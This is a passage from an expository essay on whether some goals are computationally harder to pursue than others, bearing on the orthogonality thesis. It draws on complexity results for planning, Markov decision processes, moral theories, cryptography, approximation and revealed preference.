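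He lists several solutions. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute, but the simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. The change takes very few bits to specify. If $n$ is the number of paperclips, one could replace the score $n$ with $n/(n + 1{,}000{,}000)$, which still rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1.

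The bounded maximiser still prefers more paperclips to fewer, but its attitude to risk differs from the original's. The original maximiser would give up a guaranteed million paperclips for an even chance of three million or nothing, because the gamble yields 1.5 million on average. The bounded one would decline, because it scores the guaranteed million at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.375.

De Blanc's theorem shows that one idealised agent cannot pursue a certain class of short, natural-looking goals. It does not show that a goal is harder to pursue for its own sake than for payment. A person who valued the aliens' money without limit would face the same divergent sum, multiplied by the payment per paperclip. Real agents have time to consider only finitely many hypotheses, so they always get a finite answer. With an unbounded goal, that answer may depend heavily on which far-fetched hypotheses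 the agent happened to include.

Even a bounded goal can lack a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaces AIXI's rewards with general utility functions, requires those functions to be continuous. Roughly, this means that events in the very distant future must make little difference to the score. To show why, it gives a utility function under which the agent should eventually take a certain action but would always do better to take it one step later. For example, suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ scores $1 - 1/t$ and never pressing it scores 0. No policy is optimal, because whenever the agent presses, it would have scored higher by waiting another step. Still, an agent that presses at step 1,000 scores 0.999, which is good enough for a thesis that only requires agents to score well.

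## Goals that are hard to plan for even with a perfect model of the world

An agent that can store its goal and evaluate it quickly may still have no practical way to find a policy that achieves it. The computation needed to find a good policy, $C(U)$, depends on both the world and the goal. Holding the world fixed and changing only the goal shows how much the goal contributes. In all the cases below, the agent already knows exactly how its world works and only needs to decide what to do.

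### A panel of switches

A panel has $n$ switches, each with its own lamp. All the lamps start off, and an agent's only action is to flip a switch. An agent that wants as many lamps lit as possible flips every switch once and finishes in $n$ steps.

A second agent wants to make a logical formula about the switches true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 62 is on", and it is true if every clause is true. Finding a setting that satisfies such a formula is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. The agent can check any setting quickly and reach it in at most $n$ flips, so the only difficulty is finding one that makes the formula true. With 100 switches there are $2^{100}$ settings, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that tried a billion settings per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but every known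 one takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

The first goal is easy because the agent can deal with each switch separately. It can't do this with the formula, because one clause may need switch 17 off while another needs it on. Some goals are easy even though the switches interact. If every clause mentions only two switches, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a solution or shows that there is none. The same is true of a list of demands like "an even number of switches 3, 8 and 41 are on", however many switches each demand mentions. These demands are simultaneous equations, and the agent can solve them by elimination, as in school algebra, in roughly $n^3$ steps for $n$ switches, or about a million steps for 100 switches.

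Only the family of formulas as a whole is hard. Individual formulas can be easy, such as "Switch 1 is on, and switch 2 is on, and so on." The result also does not show that wanting to satisfy a formula is harder than being paid to satisfy it. Someone whom Yudkowsky's aliens paid to satisfy the formula would face the same search, so $A(U)$, the computation needed to run an agent with that goal, increases along with $C(U)$.

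### Any solution and the shortest solution

The 15-puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame with one empty space, and the player slides tiles into the space until they are in order. Ratner and Warmuth (1990), in *The (n²-1)-Puzzle and Related Relocation Problems*, studied the puzzle on any $n \times n$ board. An agent that wants the tiles in a certain arrangement can quickly find out whether that arrangement is reachable. For example, it is impossible to swap two tiles and leave everything else in place. If the arrangement is reachable, a simple method gets there with a number of moves and an amount of computing proportional to $n^3$.

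A second agent wants the same arrangement in at most $k$ moves. Ratner and Warmuth proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. Their proof starts from a delivery puzzle in which a carrier must travel every road on a map exactly once, carrying at most two parcels on some roads and none on others. The map has a fork for each variable in a logical formula, with two parcels for "true" on one branch and two for "false" on the other. On the first round, the carrier takes one branch at each fork and delivers the parcels it collects to the clauses they belong to. It then goes round again for the parcels it left behind. Each clause needs four parcels but can receive only two per round, so the carrier can finish only if some choice of true and false makes exactly two parts of every clause true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete. Ratner and Warmuth then rebuilt the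 map out of tiles, with the empty space as the carrier.

The same contrast appears when several robots or pebbles move around a network. Polynomial-time algorithms can find a solution, but finding the best one is generally NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier work in *On Computing Makespan-Optimal Solutions for Generalized Sliding-Tile Puzzles* (2023).

An ordinary shortest-path algorithm would not help the second agent much, because it searches through the arrangements of the board, and a ten-by-ten board has more than $10^{157}$ reachable arrangements.

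The tiles illustrate a difference in terminal goals less clearly than the formula does, because few agents would value a short solution for its own sake. More often, they would want one because moves take time or fuel. An agent that cares only about the final arrangement, and has plenty of time and fuel, can ignore the hard problem of finding a short solution.

### High rewards and steady rewards

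An agent that maximises expected reward in a Markov decision process has a good method available, called dynamic programming. It starts at the last step and works backwards. If $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards at time $t+1$, then

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \right],$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For the robot workshop with 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion simple operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The method works because the best thing to do from a state onwards does not depend on how the agent got there.

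Suppose the agent also wants its total reward to be predictable. A fund manager, for instance, may want a high average return and a low variance, a standard measure of how widely results are spread around their average. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least $\lambda$ and a variance of at most $v$, in the same finite worlds where maximising expected reward takes polynomial time.

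Their proof needs only a very simple world. The agent flips a fair coin. On tails it gets nothing. On heads it walks through $n$ rooms, and in room $i$ it chooses to gain or lose $r_i$ dollars. Say there are five rooms, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 dollars. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the gain every time, which gives it 30 dollars on heads and 15 on average. An agent that wants zero variance must end with zero dollars on heads, because it gets zero on tails. To do this, it has to split the amounts into two groups with equal totals, here 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4. For long lists of large numbers, this splitting problem is NP-complete.

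Dynamic programming fails for the second agent because its best action in one branch depends on what would have happened in another. As a result, Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out, an agent that has been lucky early on may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance down.

The same rooms also make an ordinary utility function hard to maximise. Suppose the function gives a total of zero a score of 1 and every other total a score of 0. An agent can be sure of scoring 1 only if it can split the amounts evenly, so finding the best policy for this goal is NP-hard too. This example avoids the possible objection that low variance is not a terminal goal in the usual sense, because a utility function scores outcomes and a single outcome has no variance.

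The size of the numbers matters more for this result than the number of rooms. If the rewards are whole numbers from −100 to 100 and there are 100 steps, the running total can take only 20,001 values, so the agent can treat it as part of the state and plan for zero variance without much trouble. The splitting problem becomes hard when the amounts have many digits, and few real payments do. For other limits on the variance, Mannor and Tsitsiklis found only approximate methods of this kind. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem over a fixed number of steps as one that nobody could solve efficiently.

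Mannor and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent's memory can affect how hard its goal is. If the agent can base its choices on the time and its present state but not on its running total, achieving zero variance is NP-hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. Their proof uses a game that either ends at once with a reward of zero or selects a clause of a logical formula at random. If the game continues, the agent picks one part of the clause and earns 1 or −1, depending on whether that part contains a "not". It then moves to a state for that part's variable, where it must choose the opposite reward to bring the total back to zero. An agent that remembered its last reward could do this easily, but without that memory it must fix one choice per variable that works for every clause it might have come from, which means solving 3-SAT.

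### Worlds described by facts

STRIPS, a classic format for planning problems, describes a world with a list of conditions, each either true or false, and a list of operators, which are the actions an agent can take. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, to move block C from block A to the table, C must be on A with nothing on top of C. Afterwards, C is on the table and A is clear. A goal specifies which conditions should end up true and which should end up false.

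*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether any plan achieves the goal is PSPACE-complete. Finding a plan can be harder than solving an NP problem because the shortest plan may be too long to write down. Suppose the agent can always flip switch 1 on the panel, but can flip any later switch only when the one just before it is on and all the earlier ones are off. Starting with everything off, it takes $2^{k-1}$ flips to light lamp $k$. The first lamp takes one flip, the twentieth takes 524,288, and the hundredth takes about $6 \times 10^{29}$. These goals all have the same form and the agent knows how to achieve each of them, but it would not survive long enough to light the hundredth lamp.

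A computer can nevertheless determine whether a plan exists without using much memory. To check whether one state leads to another within $2^{100}$ steps, it tries each possible state as a halfway point and checks both halves the same way. Halving about a hundred times reduces the problem to single steps. Although the search could take longer than the universe will last, the computer only has to store about a hundred states of a hundred bits each at any moment.

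Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by describing a computer with limited memory as a set of operators. The goal is a single condition, that the computer accepts its input. The proof works even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Because the goal is so simple, all the difficulty in this proof comes from the world that the operators describe.

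In some of these worlds, the difficulty of planning depends on the goal. If every operator has just one precondition, planning is still PSPACE-complete when the goal may contain any number of conditions. But if the number of conditions in the goal has a fixed limit $g$, planning takes polynomial time. An agent working backwards from the goal never has to keep track of more than $g$ conditions at once, because each condition depends on at most one earlier condition. With 100 conditions and $g = 3$, the agent has to consider only about 1.3 million combinations of three conditions, each true or false. Bylander was surprised that limiting the number of conditions in the goal makes an important difference only in worlds like these. When operators can have several preconditions, a single condition in the goal may expand into many subgoals.

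The switch panel can show the same effect. Suppose the agent can set each switch only once, and each clause of a formula has its own lamp, which the agent can light once any of the clause's three switches has the right setting. To light three chosen lamps, the agent has at most 27 ways to pick one switch for each, and it can try them all. But to light all 400, it has to solve 3-SAT. Bylander used essentially this construction to show that planning is NP-complete even when each operator has one precondition and one postcondition, and the postcondition can only make something true, never false.

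Bylander also found other STRIPS worlds where, as with the sliding tiles, finding some plan is easy but finding the shortest is hard. If operators have one positive precondition and one positive postcondition, and the goal requires conditions only to be true, an agent can find a plan quickly by applying operators until nothing new becomes true. Finding the shortest plan is NP-complete, since one intermediate step might serve several goals and it is hard to choose the best set of steps. An agent arranging toy blocks can always put every block on the table and then build the towers it wants from the bottom up, but Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard.

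The complexity of STRIPS planning is still not known for every restriction on its operators. When each operator has one precondition and one postcondition, either of which may be positive or negative, Bylander proved only that planning is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still working on this case more than thirty years later, in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

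### Worlds that the agent cannot fully see

An agent can know all the rules of its world without knowing which state the world is in, like a card player who cannot see the other hands. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared agents that all want to maximise expected reward but see different amounts:

- An agent that always sees the state can find the best policy in polynomial time. The problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in P and probably does not speed up much when many processors share the work.
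- If the agent gets only partial or unreliable signs of the state, planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.
- An agent that sees nothing faces an NP-complete problem.

Planning is probably easier for a blind agent than for one with poor eyesight. The blind agent needs only a list of actions, while the other needs a response to every sequence of signs it might receive. With two possible signs per step, 100 steps allow about $10^{30}$ sequences. The agent with poor eyesight could ignore the signs and do as well as the blind one, but making the best use of them is harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computing in advance, an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy with a polynomial amount of time and memory as it went along.

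With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every partially observed world whether some plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits this result to Madani and colleagues, who published it in 1999. They also proved that the problem is undecidable for several ways of adding up rewards over time.

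Changing the goal can make the question decidable again. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) proves that an algorithm can decide whether some policy can reach a given goal state in an ordinary partially observed world, but that no algorithm can do so if the world's state is quantum. Decidability therefore depends on the kind of world as well as the goal.

The table sorts these comparisons by what differs between the easier case and the harder one.

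| Setting | Easier case | Harder case | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch panel | Light as many lamps as possible: $n$ steps | Make a formula true: NP-complete | Goal |
| Sliding tiles | Reach an arrangement: polynomial | Reach it in at most $k$ moves: NP-complete | Goal |
| Fully observed MDP | High expected reward: polynomial | High expected reward with low variance: NP-hard | Goal |
| STRIPS, one precondition per operator | At most $g$ conditions in the goal: polynomial | Any number of conditions: PSPACE-complete | Goal |
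| STRIPS, any goal | Operators without preconditions: polynomial | Two preconditions and two postconditions: PSPACE-complete | World |
| MDP over limited time, expected reward | Agent sees the state: P-complete | Agent sees partial signs of it: PSPACE-complete | What the agent sees |
| Partially observed MDP over unlimited time | Can some policy reach a goal state? Decidable | Can some policy beat a threshold? Undecidable | Goal |

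Only the rows in which the goal differs matter for the orthogonality thesis. They show that some goals are harder to plan for than others in the same world, although neither form of the thesis requires all goals to be equally hard. Each of the harder goals in these rows requires an exact or best result, or requires many conditions to be met together. None is hard because of its subject, so the lamps could stand for paperclips or hospital beds without changing the difficulty.

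### Moral theories as instructions for action

If human values or moral principles reliably led to harder planning problems than other goals, complexity would be a reason to expect fewer agents to pursue them successfully. The closest thing to a study of this question is *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), in which the philosopher Jakob Stenseke treats the main moral theories as instructions and examines what a machine would have to compute to follow them. He concludes that most of the resulting problems are intractable and that perfect moral machines are impossible.

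He treats consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, as an optimisation problem. To set aside the difficulty of prediction at first, he gives the agent an oracle that instantly scores the outcome of anything it might do. Choosing the best of $n$ single actions then takes about $n$ queries to the oracle. Choosing the best plan of up to two actions takes $n(n+1)/2$ queries, or about twice as many if the order matters. If the agent may combine any number of the actions, there are $2^n - 1$ possible plans, and the number grows even faster if order matters. Four actions, for example, allow 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does.

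The number is exponential because a plan's score may be unrelated to the scores of its parts. With no pattern to exploit, the agent cannot be sure it has the best plan until it has checked every one. The same argument applies when the scores are not moral. Stenseke introduces the problem with a salad bar. Because good ingredients may taste terrible together, someone choosing from 30 ingredients has to consider every combination to be sure of finding the tastiest, which would take about 34 years at one imagined salad per second.

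Without the oracle, the consequentialist also has to predict. Stenseke considers Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events make which others more or less likely. The probability of the last event can be computed quickly when the events form a simple chain, but the problem is NP-hard in networks of arbitrary shape. His example of planning under partial observation is a kindergarten manager who has fewer babysitters than children and wants as little mischief as possible. Any child who is not being watched may get up to something new. Finding the best schedule in the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard. A manager who wanted as much mischief as possible would face the same type of problem with the rewards reversed, so here too the hardness has little to do with good intentions.

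Deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, seems to require much less computation. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues (2020) of how hard it is to decide whether a given plan is morally permissible. Under their versions of deontology, this takes time proportional to the length of the input, while under utilitarianism it is PSPACE-complete. For rules based on avoiding harm, the problem is co-NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers are quick to verify. Utilitarianism is harder because approving a plan as the best requires knowing that no better plan exists, whereas checking a plan against a list of forbidden actions doesn't require considering any other plan.

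Stenseke argues that rules are less simple than they look. A machine with a stored instruction for every possible situation could act almost instantly, but in a world of 300 yes-or-no facts, it would need to store up to $2^{300}$ instructions. A short rule such as "do not harm others" avoids this storage but requires the machine to work out which actions cause harm. Stenseke notes that the easiest way for a machine to obey that rule may be to do nothing. For virtue ethics, which is about developing good character, he looks mainly at how much experience an agent needs to learn, rather than how much computation it needs to plan.

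He deliberately studies exact solutions, which is reasonable for someone asking whether a perfect moral machine is possible. He considers the objection that morality may only require people to do what is permissible, and replies that one would then have to justify the threshold for permissibility. The orthogonality thesis, however, requires a moral agent or a paperclip maximiser only to score well, which is much less than perfection.

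Stenseke therefore shows that moral theories can pose hard problems, but not that they pose harder problems than other goals do. An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, which Stenseke cites as Reynolds (2005), comes closer to a direct comparison. It finds hedonism less complex than either consequentialism or deontology. If the hedonist considers only its own pleasure, this is unsurprising, because adding up an action's effects on a million people takes about a million times as long as looking at its effects on one. But multiplying the work by the number of people does not turn a polynomial problem into an NP-hard one. Reynolds also puts consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes, whereas Lindner and colleagues found that their complexity differs greatly. The results evidently depend on how each author turns a moral theory into a computational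 problem.

A fair comparison would put a moral agent and a non-moral one in the same world, and the switch panel is simple enough for that. Suppose each clause of the formula belongs to a person, who is content if at least one of three switches is set the way they like. An agent that cares about only one person has an easy task. Finding a setting that makes everyone content is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A malicious agent that wants to make everyone discontent has an easy task, because it must set each switch against the wishes of everyone who cares about it, and so only has to check that no two people want opposite settings of the same switch. If some do, and the agent instead tries to make as many people discontent as it can, its problem is also NP-hard.

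## Whether the difficulty lies in the goal or in the world

Making everyone content is hard on that panel because the agent has to work out how to set each switch. If the panel also had a button that set all the switches to satisfy the formula, an agent that knew what the button did could make everyone content in one step, even though its goal would be the same.

A lock can do the reverse, making an easy goal hard. Lighting as many lamps as possible was the easiest goal on the panel. Suppose the lamps now get no power until someone opens a lock that displays a 617-digit number and accepts only its two prime factors. An agent must then factor the number before it can light any lamps. Computers can easily multiply large primes, but recovering them from the product is far harder. DeepTech's *AI的下一个数学突破会是密码学的噩梦吗？* (2026) explains that RSA and other public-key encryption systems rely on this difference.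 Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Every hardness theorem is about a combination of a goal, a world and a set of actions. Any goal that doesn't contradict itself is easy in some imaginable world, because one can imagine a button that achieves it. If "intrinsically hard" meant hard in every world, no achievable goal would be intrinsically hard.

Making a hard goal easy with a button is more difficult, though, than making an easy goal hard with a lock. Anyone can make a lock by multiplying two primes, but to wire the button, somebody first has to find a setting that satisfies the formula. They might manage this for one formula, through luck or years of work. A panel that accepted any formula and had a button that always worked would need a fast 3-SAT solver inside it. A hard goal therefore becomes easy only if something in the world has already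 found a solution or can find one quickly.

### Goals that stay hard in any realistic world

The difficulty of producing a file whose SHA-512 hash is zero doesn't depend much on the surroundings. Any machine, animal or chemical reaction that reliably produced such a file would be a method of inverting SHA-512. If computers can efficiently simulate any physical process, and no fast algorithm for inverting SHA-512 exists, then no physical process can produce the file quickly either. Quantum computers complicate this argument, because a large one could quickly factor the number on the lock, which ordinary computers apparently cannot. But for a hash function like SHA-512, the known quantum methods only speed up trial and error, and by far too little to make the search practical.

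An agent that wants the lamps lit can drill out the lock, bring a battery or ask the person who chose the primes. An agent that wants a file with a hash of zero has fewer options, because any method must produce such a file. Its one remaining shortcut is to find somebody who already has one. This kind of shortcut often works in espionage, where an agency can bribe a clerk for the key to a rival's messages. But as far as anyone knows, nobody has a file with a hash of zero.

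Some logical formulas are just as hard to bypass. One can write the rules of multiplication as clauses, with switches for the binary digits of two unknown factors and for the sums and carries. If the product is fixed at the number on the lock, the formula needs several million switches, and any setting that makes it true gives the two primes. An agent whose goal is to make this formula true has to obtain the factors in any world.

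Making as many people content as possible is a different kind of goal. It is trivial in a town where everyone wants the same switches on. In another town, people's wishes might match the clauses of the multiplication formula, and satisfying everyone would require factoring a 617-digit number. The agent's goal is the same in both towns, so the difficulty comes from what the inhabitants want. Goals seem to stay hard in any realistic world only if they require, explicitly or implicitly, the answer to a hard mathematical problem. Codebreakers and mathematicians have such goals, but staying healthy, getting rich and making paperclips do not require any particular mathematical answer.

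### Hard formulas and ordinary ones

Even in a fixed world, an NP-hardness proof concerns only the hardest inputs of each size. Software for solving logical formulas routinely handles millions of variables when the formulas come from tasks such as checking computer chip designs, because these formulas have a lot of structure that the software can exploit. An agent whose plans depended on such formulas might never be hindered by the NP-hardness of its problem.

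Cryptography provides the best evidence that typical cases can be hard too. A bank picks its keys at random, so an encryption system is useless if an attacker can work out most keys, even if a few would take a billion years. Designers need problems that are hard for nearly every random choice. They also need to make each problem together with its answer, for example by choosing two primes and multiplying them. For almost any large primes one starts with, the multiplication formula has a solution that no publicly known method can find in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

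The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse, and it is possible that every NP-complete problem has hard cases while no random choice reliably produces them. Confidence in one-way functions should therefore be no higher than confidence in P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, and he raised it by a point after the proof that VP and VNP differ.

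The security of individual cryptographic systems is even less certain. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the National Security Agency believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. These adversaries are betting that a goal they cannot achieve now will become feasible later, even though the stored messages will not have changed.

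Cryptography shows that some goals are hard in typical cases, but not that this is true of the scheduling, budgeting and moral-planning problems that theorists have proved NP-hard or worse. Cryptographers searched for problems with no exploitable structure, and there is little reason to think that everyday problems also lack it. The hardness proofs don't establish how difficult those problems typically are, so that would have to be measured.

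### Seven-eighths of a formula

An agent that can't find a perfect solution may be able to get close. Suppose the panel has a formula with 400 clauses, each of which names three different switches. If the agent sets every switch by tossing a coin, a clause fails only when all three of its switches come out wrong, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18.$$

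The average number of satisfied clauses is therefore seven-eighths of 400, or 350. This is true no matter how the clauses overlap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

With a little calculation, the agent can get at least 350 every time, without relying on luck:

1. It takes the first switch and considers both positions. For each one, it works out how many clauses would be satisfied on average if it chose all the remaining switches at random.
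2. This is a matter of adding up. A clause that is already satisfied counts as 1. An unsatisfied clause counts as 7/8 if three of its switches are still undecided, 3/4 if two are, 1/2 if one is, and 0 if none are.
3. The average of the two totals is 350, so at least one of them is 350 or more. The agent chooses that position.
4. It does the same for the next switch, and the total never falls. Once every switch is set, nothing is left to chance and at least 350 clauses are satisfied.

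Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share of satisfied clauses than coin-tossing, which Håstad calls the "random mindless algorithm" in *Efficient approximability of CSPs*. Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be completely satisfied from those in which no setting satisfies more than $7/8 + \varepsilon$ of the clauses. A fast method that always satisfied 90 per cent of the clauses of a satisfiable formula would distinguish them, because one could run it and count the satisfied clauses.

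Part of the proof uses the demands that the agent could solve by elimination, such as "an even number of switches 3, 8 and 41 are on". Elimination makes the goal easy when some setting meets all the demands at once, but it doesn't work if a few of them conflict. The agent can then still meet at least half by turning every switch on or every switch off, whichever meets more, since each demand about three switches is met by exactly one of these two settings. As the mathematics blogger vEnhance explains, Håstad proved that doing essentially better is NP-hard. Even if some setting meets 99 per cent of the demands, no fast method can guarantee meeting 51 per cent unless P = NP.

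To get from these demands to clauses, one replaces each demand with four clauses. Three switches have eight possible settings, four of which break the demand, and each clause rules out one of the four. A setting that meets the demand satisfies all four clauses, and a setting that breaks it fails exactly one. So if at most $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the demands can be met, the share of clauses that can be satisfied is at most

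$$1 - \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\right) = \tfrac78 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

If nearly all the demands can be met, nearly all the clauses can be satisfied. Anyone who could tell whether nearly all the clauses can be satisfied could also tell whether nearly all the demands can be met. Håstad needed a further argument to cover formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

Computational complexity deprives an agent that values each contented person equally of at most an eighth of what it wants, but an agent that cares only about unanimity may get nothing in the same setting. The orthogonality thesis requires only that agents score well, so it easily covers the first goal but may not cover the second for large families of formulas.

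Graded goals don't always do this well. If the switches are replaced with dials that have 101 positions, and each demand specifies the remainder when the sum of three dial readings is divided by 101, random settings meet about 1 per cent of the demands. Håstad's theorem also covers this case, and it implies that guaranteeing even 2 per cent is NP-hard when 99 per cent is possible.

Measuring success as a percentage is also a problem, because the percentage depends on where one puts zero, and a utility function doesn't settle that. Subtracting 350 from every score leaves an agent's preferences among policies unchanged, so both sets of scores represent the same goal. But satisfying 350 of the 400 clauses, which looks like near success on the original scale, scores 0 out of a possible 50 on the new one. Comparing the agent's score with what it could get by doing nothing, or by acting at random,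 would be more informative. Compared with acting at random, a 3-SAT agent with no time to search gains nothing from its intelligence in the worst case.

In October 2026, OpenAI extended this kind of result by releasing a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, due to the computer scientist Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better solutions than a standard technique called semidefinite programming does. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the paper also directly proves the main applications. One application is like seating guests at two tables so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 88 per cent of the best achievable number, and it is now proven that no fast method can guarantee noticeably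 more unless P = NP.

These limits apply to guarantees, so they are still about worst cases. The lecture slides *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems* describe a link to typical cases, but it does not show that typical cases are hard. In a random formula with very many clauses per switch, every setting satisfies close to seven-eighths of the clauses, so the formula almost certainly has no solution. If a fast algorithm could beat seven-eighths on every satisfiable formula, its failure to do so on a random formula would confirm that the formula has no solution. Håstad's theorem rules out such an algorithm if P differs from NP, but some other method might still confirm that most random formulas have no solution.

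### What a shopping record can reveal

People often seem to pursue goals that are NP-hard. A shopper who wants the most nourishing basket of whole items for fifty dollars faces an NP-hard packing problem, yet people shop every day. This could be evidence that complexity doesn't stop people from having a goal, or that economists are wrong to treat shoppers as maximisers.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, showed that purchases cannot support either conclusion. They studied consumer theory, which models a shopper as maximising utility within a budget. They proved that if any utility function explains a set of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. "Easy" means in strongly polynomial time, so the number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of quantities involved, not their size.

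A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose a record lists the prices and the basket bought on each of ten shopping trips, and the shopper spent the whole budget every time. Basket A ranks above basket B if the shopper bought A when B would have cost no more. If these comparisons contain no cycles, they can be extended to a ranking of all ten baskets. Every possible basket then gets the rank of the best recorded basket it contains, or zero if it contains none.

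A shopper with this utility function only has to check which of the ten baskets are affordable and buy the highest-ranked one. On each recorded trip, that rule picks the basket the real shopper bought, because any higher-ranked basket was too expensive. The real shopper may have spent hours on a packing problem, but the record contains no evidence of it.

The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour and doesn't make the shopper's own problem any easier. Two utility functions that agree on ten past trips may disagree on the eleventh, and someone who actually wants the most nourishing basket still has to find it. In the example, the easy function ignores every basket that contains none of the ten, so it would be a poor guide in a shop with new products. Echenique and colleagues' result is also about purchases within budgets, and it may not hold for other kinds of behaviour.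 Galambos (2019), in *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory*, considered players in a game whose choices should form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. He proved that checking whether observed choices fit this theory is NP-complete. This makes the observer's task hard, but we can't infer from it how hard the players had to think.

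The result weakens arguments for the orthogonality thesis that use examples, such as firms that minimise delivery costs or people who maximise their happiness, to prove that agents manage to pursue intractable goals. Those agents might be pursuing easier goals that have so far led to the same choices.

### Wanting something as a means

Valuing a solution for its own sake does not make any of these problems harder. An agent that wants a number's factors as a terminal goal, someone Yudkowsky's aliens pay to find them, and a burglar who needs them to open the lock must all factor the same number.

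Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than one that wants them for making paperclips. If so, the competent agents in the real world would all want resources for their own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies by following a plan down to its details. To make paperclips on a large scale, an agent needs matter, so it has to explore, so it builds interstellar probes. It needs titanium for the probes, and to move the titanium it lays the next twenty sets of rails for a cart. It has to carry out each step without spoiling the later ones.

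The hoarder needs almost the same plan, since it too has to find matter and build probes. Most of the thinking goes into questions such as how to build any probe at all, and an agent laying rails can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. Arbital also points to chess programs, the best of which judge a move by how it affects the chance of winning. They do not contain separate agents that protect the queen or control the centre regardless of the consequences, and treating a means as an end in this way would make them play worse.

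This argument assumes that the final goal adds only a simple step to the plan. It works for paperclips, because turning wire into paperclips is easy. It would fail for an agent that gathered switches to satisfy the multiplication formula, because satisfying the formula is harder than gathering the switches. Even then, the extra work comes from the formula itself.

Arbital accepts that some goals might add about 5 per cent to the computation needed for planning. Its example is an agent that promotes flourishing lives and must check that none of its own computations are sentient. This extra work also comes from the content of the goal, since a person paid to achieve the same result would have to make the same checks. The 5 per cent figure is a supposition, and nobody has measured the overhead or proved a bound on it.

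One advantage of wanting something as a means is that the agent can settle for something else. An intelligence agency that wants to read a rival's messages to learn its plans can recruit one of the rival's generals instead. An agent that wants the messages for their own sake has no substitute, so it has to solve the hard problem or go without.

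## Goals that no finite experience suffices to learn

The agents discussed so far all knew the rules of their world, even when they could not see its current state. Most agents have to discover the rules by acting, and no amount of computing power can replace trials they haven't made. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, therefore measure difficulty by the number of samples an agent needs. A sample is one observation of what happens after the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. For some short, ordinary goals, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

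### What it takes to learn a goal

Suppose an agent knows the states and actions of a Markov decision process but not the probabilities that connect them. It takes $N$ samples, going back to the starting state whenever it likes, and then settles on a policy $\hat\pi$. An unlucky run of samples can mislead any agent, so theorists only ask for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Its value must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value $V^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

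$$\Pr\left(V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^* - \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

For a goal that the agent either achieves or doesn't, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ mean that the agent must, at least 95% of the time, settle on a policy whose chance of success is within one percentage point of the best available.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective PAC-learnable if some function $C$ limits the number of samples needed in every finite world:

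$$N < C\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}, \tfrac{1}{\delta}, |S|, |A|\right).$$

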